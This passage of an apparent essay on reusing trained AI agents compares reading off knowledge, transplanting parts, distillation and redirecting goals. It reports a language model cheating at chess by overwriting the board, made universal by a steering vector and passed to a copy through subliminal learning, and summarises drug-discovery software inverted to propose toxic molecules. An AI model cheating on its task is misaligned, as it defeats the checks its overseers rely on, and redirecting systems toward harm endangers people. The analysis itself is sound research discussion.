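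Model stitching, which joins parts of two networks, shows that a part of one network can sometimes work in another that was trained separately. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used a simple trained layer to join image-recognition networks. Networks with the same design could be joined without losing performance, even when one had learned from labelled images and the other from unlabelled ones. Early layers from networks trained on more data also improved weaker networks. So, at least in vision, networks trained with different objectives can have interchangeable parts if a simple layer is trained to connect them.

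An agent's planner is a less promising candidate for reuse than the early layers of a vision network. Those layers detect edges and shapes, which is useful for most tasks that involve images, and information flows through them in one direction. The Sokoban planner was spread over more than half of its network's channels, so extracting it would mean taking most of the network. MuZero's model worked poorly or not at all without the parts that normally guide its search. For agents like these, redirecting the whole system may be easier than separating its parts.

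### Redirecting by the wrong person

Redirecting an agent avoids the problem of agent-specific parts, and earlier examples show that it can take very little work. This helps a salvager only if she does the redirecting herself.

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues, who worked on drug-discovery software, reported an experiment they had run for a conference on the misuse of science. Their system normally proposed molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic, but they changed the scoring to favour toxicity. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 candidates that met their threshold. The same ability to predict toxicity that had helped the system avoid harmful molecules now helped it find them. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the results were only predictions, and producing a working weapon from them would take much more work.

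The drug-design software was easy to repurpose because its designers had kept the goal separate from everything else. It generated candidates and scored them, and the scoring could be changed. A system that only stored a list of safe drugs would have been much less useful to a poisoner. The features that let a salvager repurpose machinery therefore let anyone else with access do the same.

How well an agent can pursue an inverted goal depends on whether it can search for new options. Suppose someone changes the delivery robot's weights so that it gains two points for every flower bed it tramples. The robot will switch to policy A, which tramples four beds, the most of any route it has stored. As with the footpath, its stored totals aren't enough to find a route that tramples every bed in town. The drug-discovery system had no such limit because it generated new candidates for each scoring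 rule.

People can redirect language models for harm without a separate scoring rule. Dubiński and colleagues had a model play chess games it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. The unmodified model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games. After they added a steering vector to its activations, it tried to cheat in every game and won 90.6% of them. They then trained a copy of the unmodified model on the steered model's number sequences, and the copy tried to cheat in 58.3% of games.

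The model could already play chess and edit files. The vector affected when the model used those skills, much as post-training seems to do for reasoning. Someone salvaging an agent could hope to find a vector with the opposite effect, but anyone who can add that vector can also remove it. Keeping a redirected agent safe therefore depends partly on controlling who can access its parameters.

### When building a new system is better

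The case for reading knowledge off an agent is strongest when people don't already have that knowledge. Unless it was designed to be easier to read, a new system trained to play chess as well as AlphaZero would contain ideas that were just as hard to understand, so starting again wouldn't avoid the work of extracting them. If the knowledge already exists in books, there is little reason to look for it inside an agent.

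Lifting a part out of an agent can save no more than the cost of training that part from scratch. Suppose vision accounts for 60% of the cost of a new robot controller, and adapting an old agent's vision would cost 5% of the same total. Reusing it then saves 55% of the total ($R = 0.55$). If vision accounted for only 3% of the total, with the same adaptation cost, reusing it would cost more than training it from scratch.

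Ordinary distillation often takes little training, because the teacher's worked examples directly show the skill that the owner wants. Subliminal learning, which passes on a skill through unrelated texts, is a poor substitute. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, the teacher learned to predict the random network by reading 50,000 examples five times, or 250,000 readings. The student read 260,000 unrelated texts 20 times, or 5.2 million readings, and did much worse. Subliminal learning matters to a salvager mainly because it can pass unwanted traits to a copy. If she wants the skill, she should train the student on the teacher's examples of it, and use a student with a different base model where she can.

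Redirecting an agent to a new goal takes the least effort when the agent already accepts goals as input or keeps its scoring separate. Otherwise, redirecting is worthwhile only if the agent has skills that would be hard to teach the base model again, and the owner must also account for the effort of checking that the old goal is gone.

| Method | If the machinery is goal-specific | If the machinery is agent-specific | Compared with building a new system |
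|---|---|---|---|
| Reading off | Yields only what mattered to the old goal | Needs a translation, or an expert who can learn from examples | Better when people lack the knowledge |
| Lifting out | The part works but doesn't help | Fails without a shared base or a cheap adapter | Better only for parts that are expensive to train |
| Distillation | The student learns only the old tasks | Mostly avoids the problem | Better when the agent will demonstrate the new task, and hidden traits can be ruled out |
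| Redirecting | The agent has a new goal but unsuitable skills | No obstacle, since the agent stays whole | Better when the goal is easy to change, or the base model lacks the agent's skills |
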